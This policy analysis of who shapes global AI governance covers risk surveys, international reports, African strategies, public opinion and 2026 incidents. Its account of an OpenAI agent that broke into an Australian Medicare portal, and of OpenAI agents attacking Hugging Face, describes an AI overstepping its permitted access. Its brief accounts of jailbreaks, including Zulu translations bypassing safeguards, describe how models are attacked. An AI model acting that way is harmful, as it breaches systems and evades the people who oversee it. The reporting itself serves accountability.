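Of the 211 experts who stated a region, 91 were from North America, 76 from Europe, 17 from Asia, 15 from Oceania, six from the Middle East, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, two from Africa and one from elsewhere. Africa and Latin America have more than a quarter of the world's people but supplied 2.4% of these experts. Samuel Segun, the lead author of the African agenda for AI safety, took part.

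Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but do not report whether experts from different regions gave different answers. The study included only two Africans, too few for a meaningful version of the comparison critics would most like to see. It therefore supports the claim that people in rich countries do most of the ranking, but does not show that other people would rank the risks differently. The data are public, so someone could at least compare the North Americans' answers with the Europeans'.

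The experts thought the public and the users of AI were the most vulnerable to the risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. One expert pointed out that a bank using a biased model faces some danger, but much less than the person it refuses a loan.

The scale may have affected the ranking as much as the choice of experts did, so an all-African panel using the same scale might have produced a similar list. Financial losses counted as "severe" up to $10 billion and as "catastrophic" from $100 billion, so an AI failure that destroyed a year of Zambia's economic output, roughly $30 billion, would fit neither category. Saeri and colleagues also accept that it is easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so.

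The probabilities warrant some caution because specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

### Two international groups of experts

Governments can also consult the *International AI Safety Report*, which selects risks to cover but does not rank them. The edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists 33 writers besides its chair, Yoshua Bengio. None gives an employer in Africa or Latin America, and only one gives an employer in Asia, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

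More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on a draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. The nominating countries included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. The United States is not on the published list.

The United Nations panel is much more diverse. Eight of its 40 members are from Africa and four are from Latin America and the Caribbean, together 30% of the panel. One of the African members, Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, co-wrote the African agenda with Segun. But the UN lists members by country rather than by where they work. Aleksandra Korolova, listed under Latvia, works at Princeton, and Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, works at a Canadian university. Counting members this way therefore exaggerates the difference between the two groups.

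The groups nevertheless cover different risks:

| Subject | *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | UN panel (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | covered | covered |
| Misuse of biology | covered | covered |
| Loss of human control | covered | covered |
| Effects on jobs | covered | covered |
| Manipulation and misleading content | covered | covered |
| Bias and the marginalizing of some groups | bias is outside its scope | covered |
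| Environmental harm | outside its scope | covered |
| Concentration of power in a few firms and countries | no section of its own | covered |
| Loss of cultures and languages | no section of its own | covered |

The history of the two groups suggests that they cover different harms because of a choice about scope, rather than because the more diverse group noticed more. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio chaired that edition too, and he co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition after consulting widely, to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems and complement the work of other groups, including the UN panel.

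The same scientist leads two groups with different lists of risks, mainly because the groups have different tasks. Leaders at the small Bletchley summit asked for the *International AI Safety Report*, while the General Assembly set the UN panel's mandate. Whoever sets the task may have more influence over the list than the scientists who write it.

Dividing the work makes sense as long as governments read both publications. An official who reads only the newer edition of the *International AI Safety Report* will learn a lot about how criminals use AI but much less about why a bank's model turns down good customers.

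### What governments and others told the UN

Before its Global Dialogue in July 2026, the UN also asked governments, companies, academics and civil society groups about their priorities and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (EIN Presswire, 2026).

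The question, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, let participants choose up to four themes as priorities for urgent action and "active engagement by your entity". The theme that came first in a group was therefore probably the one its participants chose most often. The results seem to confirm that governments, most of which represent poorer countries, have different priorities from the experts, but participants were not asked which risks were worst.

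A health ministry could believe that safety matters most but choose capacity-building because it needs to train nurses and has no frontier model to test. The themes were also so broad that two groups could both choose safety and disagree about every particular danger. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" could mean keeping control of a superintelligent system or making sure that a medical chatbot works in Amharic.

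The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The support for safety therefore probably did not come only from rich countries. Finding out whether African campaigners disagreed with African governments would require figures for each group within each region, but the press release contains no figures for any group.

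### Risk in African AI policies

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) rated how much each of a set of African government and African Union documents emphasised development and safety. They read in full 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from 2023 to 2026, issued by ten African countries and the African Union, as well as 13 national AI strategies or frameworks and the African Union's strategy.

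Every strategy emphasised development strongly. Nigeria hopes that AI will help it become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Attention to safety varied much more:

| Emphasis on safety | Strategies | Speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
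| Medium to high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments pay comparatively little attention to AI safety. Their ratings are somewhat more favorable than that conclusion, with eight of the 14 strategies rated at least medium. The choice of documents also matters. Ethiopia's strategy, for example, discusses safety far more than its leaders' speeches do.

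The risks governments did discuss were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found almost no sustained discussion of what they call structural risks, which include the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology and advanced systems that pursue goals of their own. But they also report warnings in Kenya's strategy about "data colonialism" and the power of online platforms. These warnings concern dependence and concentrated power, so governments may discuss structural risks more than Iluobe and Selvan say.

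Another reader might have given different ratings, as is usual with hand-coding, and Iluobe and Selvan do not report a check for this. They also left out some statements because of language. Their sample probably makes the continent as a whole look better than it is, because most African states have no AI strategy.

A government that leaves out the loss of human control may have considered the danger and decided that malaria matters more, or nobody in the ministry may have read about it. In the first case, the government ranks the risks differently from the experts, while in the second it hasn't ranked that risk at all, and better information might change its policy. Iluobe and Selvan think that scarce money partly explains these omissions, but that large technology companies also influence which issues governments see as priorities.

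### What the public worries about

Governments do not always share their people's fears, so opinion surveys are a better guide to what people exposed to AI think. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

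About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. The answers did not divide neatly between countries that build AI and countries that import it. People in Brazil, which buys most of its advanced AI from abroad, were about as worried as people in the United States, which builds it.

These answers are harder to interpret because awareness of AI differs between countries. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. A trader in Lagos might say she is not worried about AI because she does not know that a lender used an AI model to reject her loan application.

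The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. They recruited people online, so their samples from poorer countries probably over-represent people who are better educated and already use AI.

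Neither survey asked people to compare biased lending with an engineered pandemic, so neither shows whether the public would rank AI risks differently from the experts. Both also predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and autonomous AI became front-page news.

Pew made a closer comparison in the United States in 2024, when it asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. In each group, 55% were extremely or very concerned about biased decisions, but 56% of the public and only 25% of the experts were that concerned about AI putting people out of work. These experts worked on AI in general rather than on its risks, and Saeri and colleagues' panel took unemployment much more seriously. Still, the result fits the critics' claim quite well, since experts who can design AI systems have less reason to fear losing their jobs to AI.

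### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is sometimes called the distraction hypothesis. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe critics who believe the debate about losing control of AI uses up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that would be more useful elsewhere. The critics' examples of neglected problems include the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

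Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked the participants how they saw the different risks.

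The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Concern about immediate harms had plenty of room to fall, because it started out much higher than concern about extinction.

Research on climate change has produced a similar finding. Some psychologists thought that people had a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear would push out an old one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020, after the first wave of Covid-19. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate.

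Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis. They are weaker evidence about the effects of reading such warnings for years, because participants saw a few headlines and answered straight away. The experiments also took place in two rich countries whose people had already heard a lot about AI. Someone who first learns about AI from a story about extinction might think of AI as a distant problem.

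### Why worry differs from money and time

A government can do less about bias even if nobody's concern about it falls. People can be very worried about several risks at once, and Hoes and Gilardi did not make participants give up one concern to express another. But a minister who has time for only one AI bill this year has to choose what goes into it. In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that social problems in general compete for space in newspapers, courts and legislatures, because each has a limited "carrying capacity".

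The capacity can grow, however. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million on reducing present harms and $2 million on reducing the risk of extinction. If warnings about extinction persuade it to divide the same $10 million equally, work on present harms loses $3 million. If the warnings also attract donors who double the budget, an equal division gives that work $10 million, $2 million more than before. In both cases, the share spent on present harms falls from 80% to 50%.

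A falling share is therefore not enough to show that one risk has crowded out another. A researcher would also need to know how much funders would have spent on present harms without the warnings. She could, for example, count parliamentary hearings on biased AI before and after the May 2023 statement on extinction, and compare countries where the statement received a lot of attention with those where it received little.

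### Evidence from budgets

British spending shows why the comparison is difficult. In 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, which became the AI Safety Institute. That October it offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias in AI systems, at most 1/250 as much. It clearly considered frontier AI more urgent. But the same year Britain's public research funder gave £31 million to a programme called Responsible AI UK, which studies a wider range of harms. The figures also don't show that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to work on bias, rather than to something else such as hospitals or chips.

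On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten foundations in the United States, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI projects in the public interest. Their aims included protecting democracy and workers' rights. Warnings of extinction were receiving more attention than ever at the time, and may have helped to attract the money by making AI a more prominent subject.

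In a December 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald, a researcher who takes the danger of extinction seriously, looked for wider evidence that warnings about extinction had crowded out concern for present harms. He examined new policies, internet searches, the online followings of people who campaign against present harms, and the funding of their organisations. He found little sign that any of these had suffered since the warnings became prominent. His evidence covers only a few months, and funders often decide on grants long before organisations receive them.

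### Evidence from political agendas

Bareis and colleagues give several examples of warnings about human extinction entering politics. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a September 2023 speech. In California, the centre helped draft SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics said such bills steered the American debate towards speculative threats.

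These examples show that the warnings reached powerful people, but not that they drew attention away from present harms. The European Union adopted its AI Act the year after von der Leyen's speech. The act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The draft already covered these harms when negotiators added rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems.

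Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between Vice President JD Vance and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move extinction risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's ridicule of fears that AI will kill everyone, or with Vance's statement at the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

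The best evidence that some risks crowd out others comes from individual institutions with a fixed number of staff. Both the *International AI Safety Report* and Britain's AI Security Institute have excluded bias from their work. The report could leave bias to the UN panel, but the institute excluded it to concentrate on crime and national security, which have little to do with extinction.

Present harms can also lose attention because politicians object to the work itself. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the government's standards institute remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The administration was not trying to shift attention to extinction risks. For an American official who wanted to study biased algorithms in 2025, opponents of diversity programmes were a bigger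 threat to the work than people worried about superintelligence.

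## Whether decisions made by a few protect everyone else

A hospital in Zambia could put up with having no say in AI safety if the people who do have a say protected it anyway. Supporters of small-group governance think these decision-makers often would, because preventing a catastrophe also helps people who had no part in the decision. In 2026, American officials and companies made several decisions that affected hospitals, banks and governments abroad. These cases give some idea of how much protection reaches outsiders, and whether outsiders would have gained more from a say in the decisions or from more expertise at home.

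### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It gave the model only to selected partners so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed "to secure the world's most critical software", according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

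The partners Anthropic named at the launch were all based in the United States and included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software received the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it that spring, but testing what a model can do does not repair a country's own systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions "international partners" in the programme without naming any, so it is hard to tell how many foreign banks or governments could use the model for defence.

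People outside Project Glasswing could still benefit from it. If Google repairs a flaw in its browser, a clinic in Lusaka that uses the browser gets the repair free with the next update, without needing AI experts or a say in the project.

But the clinic has to install the update. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw the update repairs. If this takes them three days, a hospital in Oslo that updates within a day is safe from them, but a clinic that takes 30 days is exposed for 27. AI is making attackers faster. Australian officials expect it to shorten attacks from days to hours, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

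The same officials told Australian agencies in May that they didn't need the most advanced models to stay protected. Their advice, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, warns that frontier AI increases the danger from known flaws, old systems and poor security habits, so agencies should deal with those first. That advice makes even more sense for a country with few technicians, because finding a thousand flaws is of little use if nobody has time to repair them. Early access would help most with programs written for a single customer, such as a ministry's own tax system, because no outside company is likely to repair flaws in software it doesn't use.

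### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two more models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Claude Mythos 5, for trusted Glasswing partners, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Earlier controls had mostly covered chips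 and other hardware.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to *You might not be able to use Anthropic's Fable 5. Here's why* in The Indian Express. Older Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

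Americans and foreigners therefore lost the same access, but some Americans regained it sooner. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. More than 100 organizations qualified, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, both American and foreign. The Commerce Department lifted the controls that day, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

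Foreign governments could complain to Washington or tell their agencies to use another model, but they had no part in the decision. British users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before its release and Britain had access and expertise that few countries could match.

A right to be consulted might have led to exceptions for hospitals in allied countries, or at least a day's notice. But a government that invokes national security is unlikely to wait for foreign approval. Technical capacity at home would probably have helped more, because an organization with its own engineers could have moved its work to an older or open-weight model. Few organizations can have depended on Fable 5, since it had been available for only three days. A similar order against a model that hospitals had used for years would do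 much more damage.

In addition to the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, Gold reports. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

### Whether the directive made anyone safer

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Attackers can work across borders, so if this was a serious danger, removing the model protected people in every country. Engadget reported that American officials were also worried that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

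Anthropic disputes that the technique was dangerous. In its tests, less capable models could find the same flaws. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order could not remove. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter contained no evidence against it.

The order would also have protected foreigners poorly if Anthropic had been able to follow it exactly. It applied only to foreign nationals, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 to attack a bank in Nairobi, while the bank's security staff could not have used it to defend the bank.

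Anthropic's fix was more useful to outsiders. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This protects potential victims everywhere, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless programming requests for all users.

The benefits of the deal that followed were less widely shared. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to some new models, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks (ways of getting around safeguards), early copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government tests. A foreign government that wants the same would need its own agreement. Anthropic said it hoped the arrangement could offer the beginnings of a template for global coordination.

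Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily somebody can find it

None of the scale's four criteria measures how well victims can defend themselves. A jailbreak that adds little to existing tools would score low on the first criterion but could still be disastrous for a clinic running ten-year-old software. If a health ministry had helped draft the scale, it might have asked for a fifth criterion to measure victims' defenses.

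### The breach of the Medicare portal

While Australians were locked out of Fable 5, an AI agent from another American company, OpenAI, broke into one of their government's systems. On 18 June, American time, OpenAI was using the internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

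Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and written a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

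The delay was more serious than the loss of data, because anyone else who found the flaw could have used it until officials took the portal offline.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | the breach went unnoticed until OpenAI reviewed its old records |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Australian officials found OpenAI's email, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline |

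OpenAI told the government 84 days after the breach. Better monitoring in Australia might have shortened the first 55 days of that delay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia has many experts by international standards, and the agency that runs the portal has a round-the-clock security centre. But the portal was an old system of the kind the May advice had warned about, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so ordinary maintenance might have prevented it without help from a frontier model.

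A legal duty to report would have helped during the next 29 days, when Australia had to wait until OpenAI was ready to report. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to warn people even with partial information.

The government was also slow once it had been warned. OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security problems, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard about the warning nine days after the email. A member of a minister's staff suggested telling the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

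Australia would probably not have been warned even if it had held another seat in AI governance. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, but it received no warning through either. The US-China incident channel, had it existed in June, would have connected only those two countries. A country that wants to hear about breaches needs someone with a duty to report them and a staffed office to receive the report.

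### What OpenAI's own review did for outsiders

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found the Australian breach. By October it had informed more than 100 organizations around the world. Information Age reports that the company was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialized processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. Very few governments could carry out a search like this, even if OpenAI gave them the records.

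OpenAI also says it has added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If it works, the monitoring will protect every organization with a website, including those in countries that have never been represented at an AI summit. Supporters of small-group governance can fairly argue that a promise by OpenAI's engineers may protect a hospital in Lusaka more than a Zambian vote at the UN would.

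But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it keeps the promise, as Australia's parliament had to when Kwon said the company had found no incidents in the country beyond those already public. A company that had not suffered an embarrassing public attack might never have looked for other incidents.

### Australia's inquiry

The Australian parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the breach. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who apologised (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). A separate Senate inquiry also invited Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic (Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI*, 2026). A parliament has little power over a foreign executive who stays abroad, so Australians depended partly on OpenAI's wish to repair its reputation.

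On 12 October the joint committee advised the prime minister to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to show new models to Australian security agencies early, as a condition of training them in Australia.

On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans that include an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for refusing independent tests or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is a proposed crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from causing harm. The review only recommends that officials consider reporting rules, and it sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia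 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

In late November the committee published its final report, which has 46 recommendations. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems and activities, and it wants firm deadlines for reporting incidents. To encourage honesty, it would bar regulators from using information from some compulsory reports to punish the company that sent them, although they could still investigate independently.

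The condition on training in Australia would not cover an agent that OpenAI trained and tested in California. The committee suggests that companies training abroad could meet the Australian requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. Unlike Barbados, Australia can also use access to its market as leverage, since OpenAI has staff and customers there and would probably rather accept an inspection than leave.

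The committee also considered what happens when a supplier cuts off access. It recorded evidence that export controls can affect Australia even when a close ally imposes them, and recommended support for adapting open-weight models. The Australian Academy of Science would go further by charging AI companies and data-centre operators 2.5% of their revenue to pay for public computing. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Academy argues that scientific capability at home would also make Australia a stronger partner in securing access to the best foreign models. That would be useful if the events of June 2026 were repeated, but a national supercomputer would not have protected the Medicare portal.

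### The network of AI safety institutes

The network that the committee wants to rely on began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor any Latin American country was among the founders.

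The network cannot order a developer to open its models to inspectors. Its members mostly depend on voluntary agreements with the companies, and some members have much more access than others. When the American institute tests a model that OpenAI is training in California, Australia benefits only if the institute shares what it finds.

Governments may not always allow their AI safety institutes to share test results with other countries. According to Anthropic, the American institute tested both the old and new safeguards during the dispute over Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which was restricting foreigners' access to the model at the time. An institute in that position might struggle to warn a foreign government about a flaw that its own government wanted to keep secret. Australia would be safer with a written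 right to the results and staff who could understand them.

### Tests in ten languages

Sharing works better when the network tests models that anyone can download. In a joint exercise published in 2025, members tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated one set of prompts into each language, and these included requests for help with crimes and attempts to get around the safeguards. Human speakers and an AI model then judged the answers.

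The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, although the gap depended on the language and the kind of harm. Even a modest gap can mean many more harmful answers. A hypothetical model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in English and 85 in Kiswahili gives three times as many in Kiswahili. Its developer could truthfully publish only the English result and still mislead a ministry in Nairobi about how safe the model was for Kenyans.

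The human and AI judges also disagreed in some cases, so a country cannot safely rely on AI alone to judge answers. It needs people who speak the language and know which answers would be harmful locally. Kenya has this expertise, which most frontier developers lack and which costs much less than a supercomputer.

Kenya's membership probably made it easier to include Kiswahili, but Hausa and Amharic, which also have tens of millions of speakers, were not among the ten languages. Leaving them out could also endanger people elsewhere, as shown when Zulu translations got past GPT-4's safeguards.

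After people find a weakness in a model, someone still has to repair it. Kenyan engineers could retrain an open-weight model to refuse more harmful requests in Kiswahili if they had enough computing power, but people elsewhere could keep using the old version. Only the developer can repair a closed model, but the repair would reach every user at once.

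## Whether wider participation changes what is decided

Kenya's place in the testing network probably helped get Kiswahili onto the list of languages. It is harder to tell whether participation also changes what governments promise each other. One way to check is to compare declarations on AI, since a small group wrote the first and much larger groups wrote later ones. Disarmament has a longer record of majorities acting without the great powers. A few governments and companies have also asked the public directly about AI.

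### From Bletchley to New Delhi and Geneva

About three times as many governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and its two co-chairs wrote a summary afterwards. The table compares the full texts of the two declarations with the co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence". The declarations come from the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), and the four areas come from the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

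| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 | Geneva areas of convergence, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks and misuse of biology | named | only "security" in general | not named |
| Loss of human control | named | not named | not named |
| Bias, privacy and human rights | named | not named | human rights, especially protecting children |
| Unequal access to AI | mentioned | main theme | main theme |
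| AI's demand for energy | not named | named | not named |
| Duties of developers | a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | none | none |
| Duties of governments | build shared evidence, risk-based policies and a research network | none beyond continued cooperation | none, though investment and cooperation are "essential" |

The Bletchley declaration uses "risk" or "risks" 18 times and mentions the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The New Delhi text never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments mostly "take note" of initiatives, which commits them to nothing. The Bletchley commitments were also weak, qualified five times by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", but a journalist can at least check whether a government has developed any safety tests.

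The addition of more countries cannot fully explain why the 2026 New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "risk". Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text, although they had warned of catastrophe in 2023.

The host had also changed, and India had organised its summit around development and access. The United States had a new president who disliked international rules on AI. Davies (2025) recalls in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that the American and British governments refused to sign a declaration in Paris, a year before the Indian summit, calling for AI that was, among other things, inclusive, ethical and safe. If India wanted the United States to sign in New Delhi, it therefore had a reason to avoid such language, although nobody has shown that this is why its text left it out.

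A body with a large membership can still address safety. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. All 193 members accepted a call to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution left out military AI, which probably made agreement easier.

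Wider participation more plausibly explains the new emphasis on access. Three African countries supported the main text at Bletchley, compared with 12 in New Delhi, and the UN's advisory body had already found that some regions wanted more attention to computing power and capacity. India would probably have promoted these subjects even with fewer participants, but it could hardly have presented them as a global demand.

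Participation may also have influenced the companies. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026), the hosts announced two voluntary company commitments alongside the declaration. One was to improve tests of how AI systems work in different languages and cultures, which would help a Kenyan user more than most of the declaration would. But companies also made commitments at the smaller Seoul summit in 2024, where 16 of them promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. At each summit, the commitments suited the theme and depended on the companies to keep them.

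Fortune reports that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some left with mixed feelings. The summit produced a text about those countries' priorities, but the text did not require anyone to share chips or models.

### The UN Global Dialogue

The Dialogue in Geneva gave more states a place than any of the summits had. The General Assembly established it by consensus through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. Its mandate is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It meets for up to two days a year and cannot write binding rules.

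CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations from outside government. Other accounts give over 4,200 participants and about 170 countries. If the lower country count is right, at least 30 UN members sent nobody, perhaps because small foreign ministries cannot staff every meeting.

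In a press release carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN said developing countries would take part "with full standing to shape outcomes", not as observers. But the main outcome was a summary written by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and no government had to accept its wording. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against reducing the meeting to two days of scripted national statements.

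The co-chairs found agreement on four points. AI has great promise for development if people also weigh its risks and countries gain capacity as well as access. Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI. Everyone involved should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

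The third point hides a disagreement. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns examined the written statements. The statement from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did those from Japan, Türkiye and a group of states that promotes capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to be based on international human rights law.

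The Group of 77's omission of human rights doesn't show that its members, who include Uruguay, opposed them. A joint statement contains only what every member will accept, so some governments can want to go further than the statement does. The co-chairs still had some freedom to decide what counted as convergence, and a different pair might have left human rights out.

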